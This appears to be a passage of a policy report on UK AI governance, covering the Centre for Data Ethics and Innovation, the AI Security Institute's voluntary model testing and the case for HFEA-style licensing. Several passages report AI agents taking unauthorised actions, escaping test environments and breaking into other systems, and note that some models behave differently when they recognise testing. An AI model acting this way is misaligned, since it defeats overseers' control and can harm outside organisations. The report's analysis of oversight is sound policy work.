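| Advice | Recommendations, including on where to regulate | Published recommendations, with a reply promised within six months |
| Regulation | None at first, but possibly rules and fines later | None |
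| Staff | Technical, legal, social science and design specialists | Civil servants from the sponsor department |

Most respondents to the government's consultation agreed that the centre should not be a regulator. Some suggested giving it a power to request information, which would have brought it closer to Mulgan's plan. The government put off deciding on the centre's powers until it legislated.

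The chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State, whereas the RCEP had chosen nearly all its own subjects. The centre had to give independent advice but also consider Britain's "attractiveness as a place to invest" in data-driven technology. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to business might not challenge unethical practice, while some businesses complained that the centre focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation.

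Ministers strengthened the original plan by promising to answer substantive recommendations within six months and to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament. These promises resembled the duties in the Climate Change Act, except that no law required ministers to keep them. The government called a statutory footing the best way to secure the centre's "long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness", and said it would legislate after a trial period.

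### Why ministers dropped the promise of a statute

In September 2021 the data minister, John Whittingdale, announced that the centre's main job would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". He said its status as an expert committee inside the ministry was "adequate" for this, so he had no plans to put it on a statutory footing. It would also stop reporting separately to Parliament. His statement appears in the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

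Whittingdale's argument was consistent, because a team that carries out a minister's policy needs little protection from that minister. But he had removed the need for independence by changing the centre's job. In 2018 ministers had asked it to find gaps in the law and recommend how to fill them, and it could hardly do this freely if its main task was to deliver the policy it was supposed to examine.

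Whittingdale also appointed a new advisory board under an interim chair, Edwina Dunn. The minutes of its first meeting, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, list twelve members, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Marion Oswald, a legal scholar.

### Bias, assurance and public-sector algorithms

Ministers had given the centre its first two subjects in the 2018 Budget: the use of data to shape what people see online, and bias in decisions made with algorithms. Software trained on an employer's past hiring decisions, for example, can repeat the prejudices in them. The centre published its review of online targeting in February 2020 and its review of bias that November. The second review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. One of its recommendations was that the government require public bodies to be open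 about algorithms that significantly influenced important decisions about individuals.

The centre later put much of its effort into AI assurance, the audits, tests and certificates that a company can use to show that a system works as claimed. In *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), the centre described its aim as giving organisations confidence that AI works "the way they expect". Companies could ignore the centre's guidance, so its effect on them is hard to measure.

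The call for openness led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool, for instance to help decide who is eligible for a benefit. Anyone can read the completed forms online.

The standard had been in use since early 2022, but few departments adopted it while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use it. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, so the voluntary period had produced about six. Departments then met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified that March, and the total had reached 125 when the OECD's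 AI website published *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

### The end of the board and the break-up of the centre

The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed that the board, which by then had eight members, closed on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Another member said officials had told the board at short notice, around August.

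The government's explanation was that the members' fixed terms had ended. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), the minister Viscount Camrose said the centre would draw on "a broader pool of expertise" from across the department. This could have brought in more specialists, but the board's members had gone through the standard public appointments process, and the board kept minutes. An official who consults one specialist about one project can choose someone agreeable and need not publish the advice.

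In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping the word "ethics". The department said the new name highlighted the unit's role in helping organisations to adopt AI responsibly.

The unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the department divided the unit's staff among three teams, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced. The Government Digital Service took on public sector work, including the transparency standard; the AI Opportunities Unit took on assurance; and a digital inclusion team took on research into public attitudes. The department also promised a new Responsible AI Advisory Panel. When an MP asked that October where the unit's functions had gone, a minister gave the same list, recorded in Parallel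 Parliament's *Innovation* (2025).

The centre's transparency work is the easiest part of it to trace in 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March the team responsible studied whether the published records improved public understanding and trust.

### How effective the centre was

The centre had one clear success in getting its advice adopted. In 2020 it recommended compulsory openness about public-sector algorithms, and central government departments had to comply from 2024. Anyone counting adopted recommendations after three years would have marked this one as a failure, as with the RCEP's proposal on industrial pollution. The success was partial because the requirement is government policy, not law, so ministers could withdraw it as easily as they withdrew the promise of a statute.

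The centre set no limits on what anyone could do with AI, so it can hardly be judged on whether people kept to them. A department that publishes a record of a flawed system has complied with the standard and can keep using the system.

The centre did worst on survival. Its board lasted less than five years, and its original name little more than five. Some of its functions continue, unlike those of the RCEP, but no part of government now has the job ministers gave the centre in 2018, which was to give independent public advice on AI ethics across the whole economy.

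### Weak legal standing or unwanted advice

Ministers could easily change the centre and then break it up because it had no statute. Whittingdale used a written statement to turn it from an adviser into a delivery team, and ministers did not need even that to close its board. An Act would probably have forced them to defend both decisions in Parliament, as they had to defend their plan to abolish the HFEA.

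But a statute would not necessarily have made ministers listen. Jacqui Smith overruled the drugs council on cannabis even though an Act had established it, and the RCEP influenced policy for decades without one. The RCEP's advantages over the centre were its choice of subjects and its long life.

A second explanation is that the centre had too much to do. Respondents to the 2018 consultation called its functions ambitious and broad for a new body with a modest budget. Parliament kept adding to the list. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) records that the committee wanted the centre to guide the creation of "data trusts" for sharing information, investigate how people could move their data between companies, and produce guidance on making AI systems intelligible. Some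 of this overlapped with the work of other bodies. Andrews, in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, notes that the committee doubted whether ministers had planned the centre, the Office for AI and the AI Council "in concert with one another".

A broad remit alone is not a convincing explanation. The RCEP could study almost any threat to the environment, and it coped by choosing a few subjects and studying them closely. The centre's first two reviews also had specific subjects.

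The stronger part of this explanation is that ministers lost interest. A former senior official at the centre told The Record that it had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The official said the Office for AI, which sat squarely inside government, was struggling to get attention too. By 2023 Rishi Sunak's government was more concerned with the most capable AI models, and had given £100 million to a taskforce that became AISI. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, also saw central government putting more emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks.

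The history of the transparency standard supports people who worked for the centre and blame ministers for its failures, even though they have an obvious reason to do so. Departments published far more records once ministers made the standard compulsory, which did not require a new Act. Ministers' indifference therefore explains the centre's small influence better than its lack of a statute does, although the lack of a statute better explains why it disappeared. A legal duty to respond would at least have made ministers' indifference harder to hide.

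### What the centre could do from inside government

The centre's staff were civil servants, so they could work with colleagues on the details of disclosing departments' algorithms. They could design a form that officials would agree to fill in and help each department complete it. Campaigners could have demanded disclosure, but they would have struggled to do this work. When ministers decided in 2024 to require disclosure, they had a standard ready to use.

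Even then, getting departments to use the standard took persistence. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for this, explains in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that the 2024 announcement secured backing from ministers and senior officials, but that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would send in their records. Her team drew up a plan to win departments over. An outside critic would rarely have had the access to do this, and might have lost interest after the announcement.

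The disadvantage is that the government reports on itself. The target for the end of 2025 covered only tools that departments had identified, and left out the public bodies attached to those departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets officials withhold information that might harm law enforcement or somebody's commercial interests. It only encourages organisations outside central government to publish records, so police forces and local councils, which the centre examined in its review of bias, can choose not to. Mulgan's commission would have had the power to investigate their systems even if they had published nothing.

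## What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Companies have let the AI Security Institute (AISI) examine some of the world's most capable AI models before releasing them. But no Act established AISI, and it cannot demand a model, just as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could not make anyone show it an algorithm. It also cannot delay a release or punish a developer. What it achieves depends on whether developers cooperate and ministers act on its findings.

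### A research institute in the Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development was "surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, acknowledged that developers were making AI more powerful faster than anyone could make it safe, and proposed to start by finding out what the systems could do.

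Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that Andy Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, when he abolished AISI's parent ministry in July 2026. The Institute for Government warned that breaking up the ministry would take up time and attention, just as the department had recovered from the disruption of being created. But the move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, whose new AI Taskforce is also at the centre of government.

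Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are AISI's directors. Jade Leung, who helped to build its research programme as chief technology officer, gave up that full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. The institute employs more than 100 technical specialists. According to its website, it has £66 million a year and priority use of the government's supercomputers. That budget is more than eight times what the HFEA gets from fees and grant together. On 24 October the Treasury announced another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of the existing budget, for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

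### How the institute gets and tests a model

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its release, requires the developer's consent. The developer decides which version to share, how early to share it and how much of its workings the testers can see. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen the companies' safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had recently highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided, which goes beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

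Testers then give the model sets of tasks. Some measure whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network or copy itself without help. To test its safeguards, they also try to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. AISI also studies whether a model behaves as its developer intended, and whether people could keep control of it if it did not. It publishes much of the software it uses, including a testing tool called Inspect, so other researchers can build on its methods.

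AISI works with developers to improve their safety measures. It briefs ministers and allied governments on its findings, some of which it publishes, and it may test a model again after release. It does not issue a pass or a fail, and the company decides whether to release the model and what to change first.

AISI's findings are not binding decisions, so a developer that disagrees with one has nothing to appeal against. The HFEA can suspend a clinic's licence while the two sides argue. AISI can try to persuade the company, tell ministers or publish its evidence. Ministers have also been relying on persuasion. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

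Publishing findings can also be difficult, because a company that shares secrets with an evaluator will want some of them kept confidential. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to Andy Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work, though he did not name the evaluator. Byrne posted a transcript of the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

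### What the tests have found

AISI's best-known result comes from its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quoted Narayan as saying the institute's researchers had found it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber".

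Even if the model fails seven times in ten, an attacker who can cheaply run it again needs only one success. A simulation is easier than a real network in one respect, since a real company's security staff might notice the attack and respond. The trend is perhaps more important than this one result. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that this doubling had sped up.

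The Bank of England and the Treasury acted on the April finding by arranging to discuss the threat to the financial system with finance chiefs. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). However, the decision to hold Mythos back from general release was Anthropic's.

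In August AISI reported that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic had already admitted that some of its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In September it published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. AISI's report therefore gave the public outside evidence of a problem it would otherwise have known about mainly from the companies.

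### When Anthropic withheld a model

On 1 September Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model first, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Because only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, AISI could not sign up as a customer afterwards, as it could for a model on general sale.

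Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but the government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

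Ministers then spent several weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute. Narayan described the talks to Parliament on 12 October in his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not mention any model from Anthropic. So the refusal had not spread to every developer, but ministers now had to negotiate to keep an arrangement that AISI's supporters had treated as one of its main strengths.

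### Independence from ministers and companies

Ministers have already changed AISI's direction once without legislation. They created it in 2023 partly because they worried that chatbots might give biased advice or promote extreme views. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. That October a minister, Baroness Lloyd, described its work as research on cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and did not include bias (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*).

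The institute's work changed less than its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter for the libraries of both Houses that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In 2026 AISI still had a research programme on how AI systems influence people's views. But a minister could end that programme without asking Parliament.

AISI also has weaker obligations to Parliament than the HFEA, since no Act requires ministers to lay an annual report on its work. In July 2026 Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and jobs. The committee waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

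The institute has close links with AI companies. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Sunak later became an adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' appointments noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions in office that affected AI companies. When the Treasury announced AISI's extra £120 million, it also welcomed up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for a separate government laboratory on biological threats. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding, and the August report suggests that AISI is willing to embarrass the companies it depends on. The risk is that a researcher who may want a job at a company,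 or an official who needs its next model, will hesitate to judge it harshly.

The HFEA's membership rules guard against a similar risk, but ministers face no such limits at AISI. AISI's advisory board consists of leading figures in national security and machine learning, which gives it plenty of specialist knowledge, but it has no guaranteed place for lay members.

It would be hard to recruit the technical staff under stricter rules. People who can test a frontier model can also get a job building one, and a ministry cannot offer them shares in a fast-growing company. AISI can offer them early access to rival companies' models, a lot of computing power and a chance to influence government. It says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and it has assembled a larger technical team than most public bodies could hope to recruit. It is less clear that it can keep them, particularly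 after a year in which it changed ministries and its chief technology officer stopped working full-time.

### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI development. The prime minister read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published all four pages that afternoon.

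In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They did not know how far it would go, but one possibility was "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable systems without human involvement. They believed AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the directors saw "significant limitations" in existing safety techniques and "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

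Burnham handled this uncertainty better than ministers had handled the advice on BSE. He quoted the directors' doubts along with their warning, and let the public read the whole letter. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: people should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how well developers manage the risks, and governments should try to spread the benefits. The experts might work inside the developers' laboratories.

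The letter is good evidence that AISI can get the prime minister's attention, but weaker evidence that it is independent of him. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, so a warning from his own experts supported a policy he had already chosen. Unlike David Nutt, AISI's directors have not yet contradicted a minister in public. If they conclude that a government plan is dangerous, ministers will have no legal duty to publish the directors' advice or reply to it.

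### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that AISI has more capacity overall. But most of the leading developers are based in the US, and its government has other ways to put pressure on them. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. An executive order earlier that month had included no mechanism for blocking a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, and within weeks the government lifted the controls on the model that was on general sale. The policy researcher Helen Toner called export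 control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it also cut off allies who needed the models for cyber defence. The process was not very open either. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups on the left and right were still asking in September to see the administration's framework for AI security.

### Whether voluntary access is a strength

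Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to the access and trust it has produced. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the Lords in June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release. Tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* credits AISI with becoming developers' "trusted partner" for testing dangerous capabilities. A company may show a research partner unfinished work or details of how its safeguards fail, which it would keep from an inspector. If the law required cooperation, its lawyers might advise it to hand over the minimum. Researchers may also prefer doing science to enforcing rules.

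The European Union's experience gives this argument some support. The EU has an AI Act, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA does not enforce the Act against developers.

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) argues that a state needs expertise as well as laws. Its example is the early laws to protect children in factories, which achieved little until Britain appointed four inspectors in 1833. But the example also suggests that experts need legal powers. The inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, and AISI has no such right of entry despite its expertise.

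Critics made the same point after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. A developer has most reason to withhold a model when it expects an unwelcome result or is rushing to release it, which is when an outside test would be most useful. A voluntary system can also discourage frank criticism, because a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Anthropic's refusal came weeks after AISI had reported on the behaviour of the company's agents, but there is no evidence that the two were connected, and OpenAI, which the same research had embarrassed, still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

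The bodies that ran voluntary control of embryo research in the 1980s had leverage over researchers because they also controlled research grants and professional standing. AISI has no comparable leverage over AI companies worth hundreds of billions of pounds. They benefit from its reputation, since they can tell customers that government scientists have examined their models, but they don't need it.

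Ministers have so far defended AISI's lack of statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. They gave this answer when an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. When another MP called voluntary commitments insufficient, a minister cited the existing rules and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Such rules can protect a patient or a customer from a faulty product, but they do not help AISI examine a model that its developer has not yet released or that only selected partners can use.

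The voluntary approach worked well while the companies wanted British testing and Washington did not object. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects the United States to treat its lead in AI increasingly as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He may be too pessimistic, given how soon the institute was testing new models from OpenAI and Google. Giving AISI legal powers, as some have proposed, would deal with a developer that decided on its own to refuse cooperation, but would be much less useful if the American government told the developer to refuse. This is presumably why British ministers took their case to Washington as well as to the companies.

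## Where embryo licensing is a good model for frontier AI and where it is not

A regulator modelled on the HFEA would have much more power than AISI, because developers would need its permission before starting work. Licensing would be a good way to hold a named person to account and to set conditions on a project in advance, but a poor way to decide what to forbid. It could do nothing about models already published for anyone to copy.

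### Harding's case for the Warnock precedent

In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding (2024) looks for lessons in the history of the space race, IVF and the internet, and rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She thinks society should decide what AI is for, and uses the Warnock inquiry to show how it can. A committee chaired by a philosopher set clear moral limits, Parliament made them law, and the research went ahead within them.

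Harding also argues that the political, moral and legal clarity of the Warnock settlement encouraged investment and growth in embryology, contrary to the common view that regulation kills innovation. Scientists could plan their work, and investors had less reason to fear a sudden ban.

*Regulation and innovation* (Willetts 2026) gives a modern example of how unclear law can deter investors. David Willetts, a former science minister, chairs the Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to clear regulatory obstacles to new technology. A law of 1835 bars "carriages" from pavements, and no court has decided whether a delivery robot is a carriage. Embryo researchers faced much worse uncertainty in 1985, when MPs voted by a large majority for Enoch Powell's proposed ban on their research.

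### Whether licensing helped British science and business

People who knew the system disagree about its effects. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, has said that Britain led the world in stem cell research from 2001 on the basis of its 1991 licensing system. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust contrasts her claim with a 2007 remark by the fertility doctor Lord Winston, who said that America had "an unregulated scientific community" and was producing the most respected papers in the field.

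Neither claim settles the matter, because much stem cell research uses no embryos and the United States spends far more on science than Britain does. America also had some restrictions. The New Atlantis, an American journal, notes that since 1995 Congress has barred federal money from research that creates or destroys human embryos, though the law gives embryos little other protection. Still, if Winston was right about the papers, a country could lead the field without British-style licensing.

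Britain had other advantages. Scientific American reported that scientists who had moved to Britain, including one who went from Germany to Newcastle, stressed how supportive politicians and the public were. Britain had also opened the world's first stem cell bank. Public funding, however, was modest by international standards.

The law gave scientists much less certainty about work that Parliament had not foreseen. In 2006 the stem cell researcher Stephen Minger wanted to put human DNA into animal eggs, because human eggs were scarce. According to the Baker Institute's *UK Stem Cell Policy*, it was unclear whether this was legal and how it should be regulated. The government had earlier promised to ban such hybrids, but Parliament allowed them in 2008. A commentary from the Progress Educational Trust concluded that Britain was perhaps better at developing mainstream research than "innovation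 at the edges of knowledge", where speed matters more. The director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since warned in PoliticsHome that the Act "now risks becoming a barrier to innovation".

The growth of the fertility business is also weak evidence for Harding's claim. Private equity firms have invested in clinics, but their investment was in treatment, where the HFEA has little control over what clinics sell or how much they charge. Most of the wider life sciences industry never needed an embryo licence.

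A narrower version of her claim holds. By legislating in 1990, Parliament removed the threat of a ban, leaving researchers clearly better off than they would have been under Powell's bill. It is much less clear that they did better than they would have under lighter rules.

AI developers have less to gain from this kind of certainty, since investors have put huge sums into their companies without waiting for a British licence. But developers face sudden government action, as Anthropic did when the US government used export controls against it. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least make such decisions easier to predict.

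### What would need a licence

Suppose a company plans a frontier training run, which uses many thousands of chips for months to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Suppose also that the data centre is in Britain, where inspectors could visit it, since this is the case in which embryo licensing is most likely to be a good model.

The embryology Act covers work on physical material. An AI law would need another way to separate the most capable models from ordinary software, and the usual proposal is to count the calculations used in training. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes an American order of October 2023 that required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

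An inspector could check a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations almost as easily as the 14-day limit on embryo research. The inspector would need to know only the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. They would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

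A high threshold would also limit the burden to a few companies. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that Britain cannot rely on progress staying so concentrated. If many more companies reached the frontier, AISI might not have enough specialists to evaluate their models.

A regulator could step in at other points besides training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and letting customers use it over the internet. The HFEA already does something similar by licensing research and treatment separately. An AI company could likewise get permission to train and study a model but not to sell it.

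### Who would answer for the work

The rule that one named person must answer for the licensed work would apply to frontier AI almost unchanged. That person would need the authority to halt the training run. Their counterpart in a clinic owned by a large group may lack the authority to stop the clinic's work.

British banks work under a stronger version of the rule. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) compare several regulated sectors for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. They explain that financial regulators set conduct standards for senior managers, and can fine managers who breach them or suspend their approval to do the job. They suggest that similar rules would give AI developers more reason to put consumers first.

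A senior manager could fairly answer for how a company trained, tested and protected its model. It would be harder to hold that manager responsible after another company had modified the model and built it into a product. In a fertility clinic, by contrast, one team usually handles the embryo throughout.

### Forbidden purposes and the missing fourteen days

Embryo research must serve a purpose listed in law. EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in the United Kingdom* gives several of these purposes, including better treatment for infertility and more effective contraception. Research the law does not explicitly permit is forbidden, as Spiked's *Keeping the research in an embryonic state* (2007) pointed out.

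The list of permitted research purposes works because a scientist knows at the start what an experiment is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what the model will be used for. It might write on the application that customers would use the model for medical research, advertising and writing software, among thousands of other things. Accepting this would mean approving nearly every purpose, but a regulator that rejected it could hardly license a general-purpose model at all.

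Parliament could forbid capabilities instead. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, wants to prohibit AI that can replicate itself without authorisation. But a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it during or after training, so the regulator could not enforce the ban by reading an application. Some capabilities are also useful as well as dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them.

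Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the 14-day limit. Calculations are as easy to count as days, but the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. A human embryo reaches roughly the same stage at 14 days now as it did in 1984, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing. A limit that caught only the most dangerous models one year could miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

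People also disagree about which harms a limit should prevent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) divides AI harms into those from the supply chain, accidents, misuse and wider effects on society. It points out that bodies such as the Climate Change Committee rest on a clear consensus about the danger, and that there is no such consensus about AI. The 14-day limit appealed to people with different concerns, but a cap on the size of training runs would do nothing for someone worried mainly about biased recruitment software.

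### What inspectors could find

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that governments may soon require companies to get approval for frontier training runs, report how they use their computers and meet security standards. Auditors would visit data centres, and independent specialists would test the model throughout training. An inspection every two years, the legal minimum for clinics, would be too rare because a company could finish a training run between visits.

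Inspectors could confirm the number of chips, the security of the building and whether the company had done the tests it promised, but they would find it much harder to establish that the model was safe. A laboratory's records show whether an embryo has been kept past the legal limit, but a data centre's records do not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. To find out, testers have to try to produce the dangerous behaviour. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may have asked the wrong questions or given it the wrong tools. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

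Davies and Smakman add that a good result in one setting may be a poor guide to how a system performs in another. A licence could do harm if ministers treated it as proof of safety, as they treated the early advice on BSE. The regulator would need to publish any risks its testers could not rule out.

### Conditions that take effect in time

Licence conditions are probably the most useful thing an AI regulator could borrow from the HFEA. The regulator could require a company to protect its model's weights from theft, pause at agreed points for outside tests and restrict how its own staff used the unfinished model. These conditions would reduce the danger even if nobody could predict everything the model would be able to do.

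However, the HFEA's appeal process can delay a new condition for many months, which would be too slow for frontier AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within half a year of AISI's test of an earlier Mythos model. A developer with the same appeal rights as a clinic could still be appealing against a condition on one model when it released the next. Conditions on a training run would have to apply immediately, with a quick appeal afterwards to protect the company from an unreasonable regulator.

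The rules would also have to change quickly. The HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) suggests that Parliament should set principles and let the regulator specify which techniques it can license, so that decisions on new treatments do not have to wait for new legislation. This arrangement would suit AI even better. Willetts cites British space law as a warning against writing detailed rules too early. Parliament passed a framework for launches in 2018, and parts of both the framework and the regulations that followed already need revision.

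### Reporting incidents and withdrawing a licence

A duty to report incidents would be easier to copy because it does not depend on an agreed list of forbidden capabilities. An AI company would have to tell the regulator if someone stole a model's weights, an agent got out of a test environment or customers used the model for serious crime. It should also report near misses, as clinics must.

The regulator could not assume the reports were complete. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of harmful drug reactions in Britain go unreported. Doctors and patients report these reactions voluntarily, so a legal duty on AI companies should produce more complete reporting. But a company may never learn what customers do with a model they run on their own computers.

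Withdrawing the licence would work while the company still controlled the model. The regulator could order the company to stop training or to cut off customers who used the model over the internet. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would suffer, much as patients do when a clinic closes halfway through their treatment, so the order might have to give these customers time to switch.

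Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model, even if the company later loses its licence. Withdrawing the licence would not stop someone who had stolen the weights either. The embryology Act allows gene editing in the laboratory but not in a pregnancy, where nobody could reverse the result. An AI law could likewise allow companies to study models that they would not be allowed to publish.

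### Developers and customers in other countries

A British licensing body could inspect data centres in Britain, but most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and its inspectors would have no right to enter a building in Texas. If Britain required a licence for training and other countries did not, a company could train its model elsewhere. Some fertility patients also avoid British rules by going abroad, but they have to travel, whereas a customer in Leeds can use a model hosted in Texas without leaving home.

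Britain could instead license the supply of models to British customers, wherever developers trained them. It already does this for medicines, with mixed results. Davies and Smakman found that regulators in smaller markets tend to follow the American and European ones, whose markets together account for well over half of the world's sales of original medicines. They think Britain is in a similar position on AI and would gain little by setting much weaker rules than its larger neighbours. By the same reasoning, a developer that disliked much stricter British rules could afford to lose its British sales.

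Refusing a licence would also protect people less in AI than it does in embryology. When the HFEA refuses to license an experiment on embryos, the experiment does not happen in Britain. If an AI regulator kept a model out of Britain because it was good at breaking into computers, a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, while the hospital's own security staff could not use it for defence. Licensing the supply of models therefore works better against faulty products than against attacks from other countries.

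### Medicines, aviation and finance as models

Medicines regulation is better suited than embryo licensing to products whose effects nobody knows at the start. A new drug normally goes through at least three phases of trials, beginning with a few healthy volunteers, and moves to the next phase only if it has met targets set in advance. A regulator could require an AI company to pass tests on a smaller model before training a larger one, or to release a model to a few customers before selling it widely. Davies and Smakman stress that drug companies can help develop the measures of success, but that regulators have the final say over what counts as evidence.

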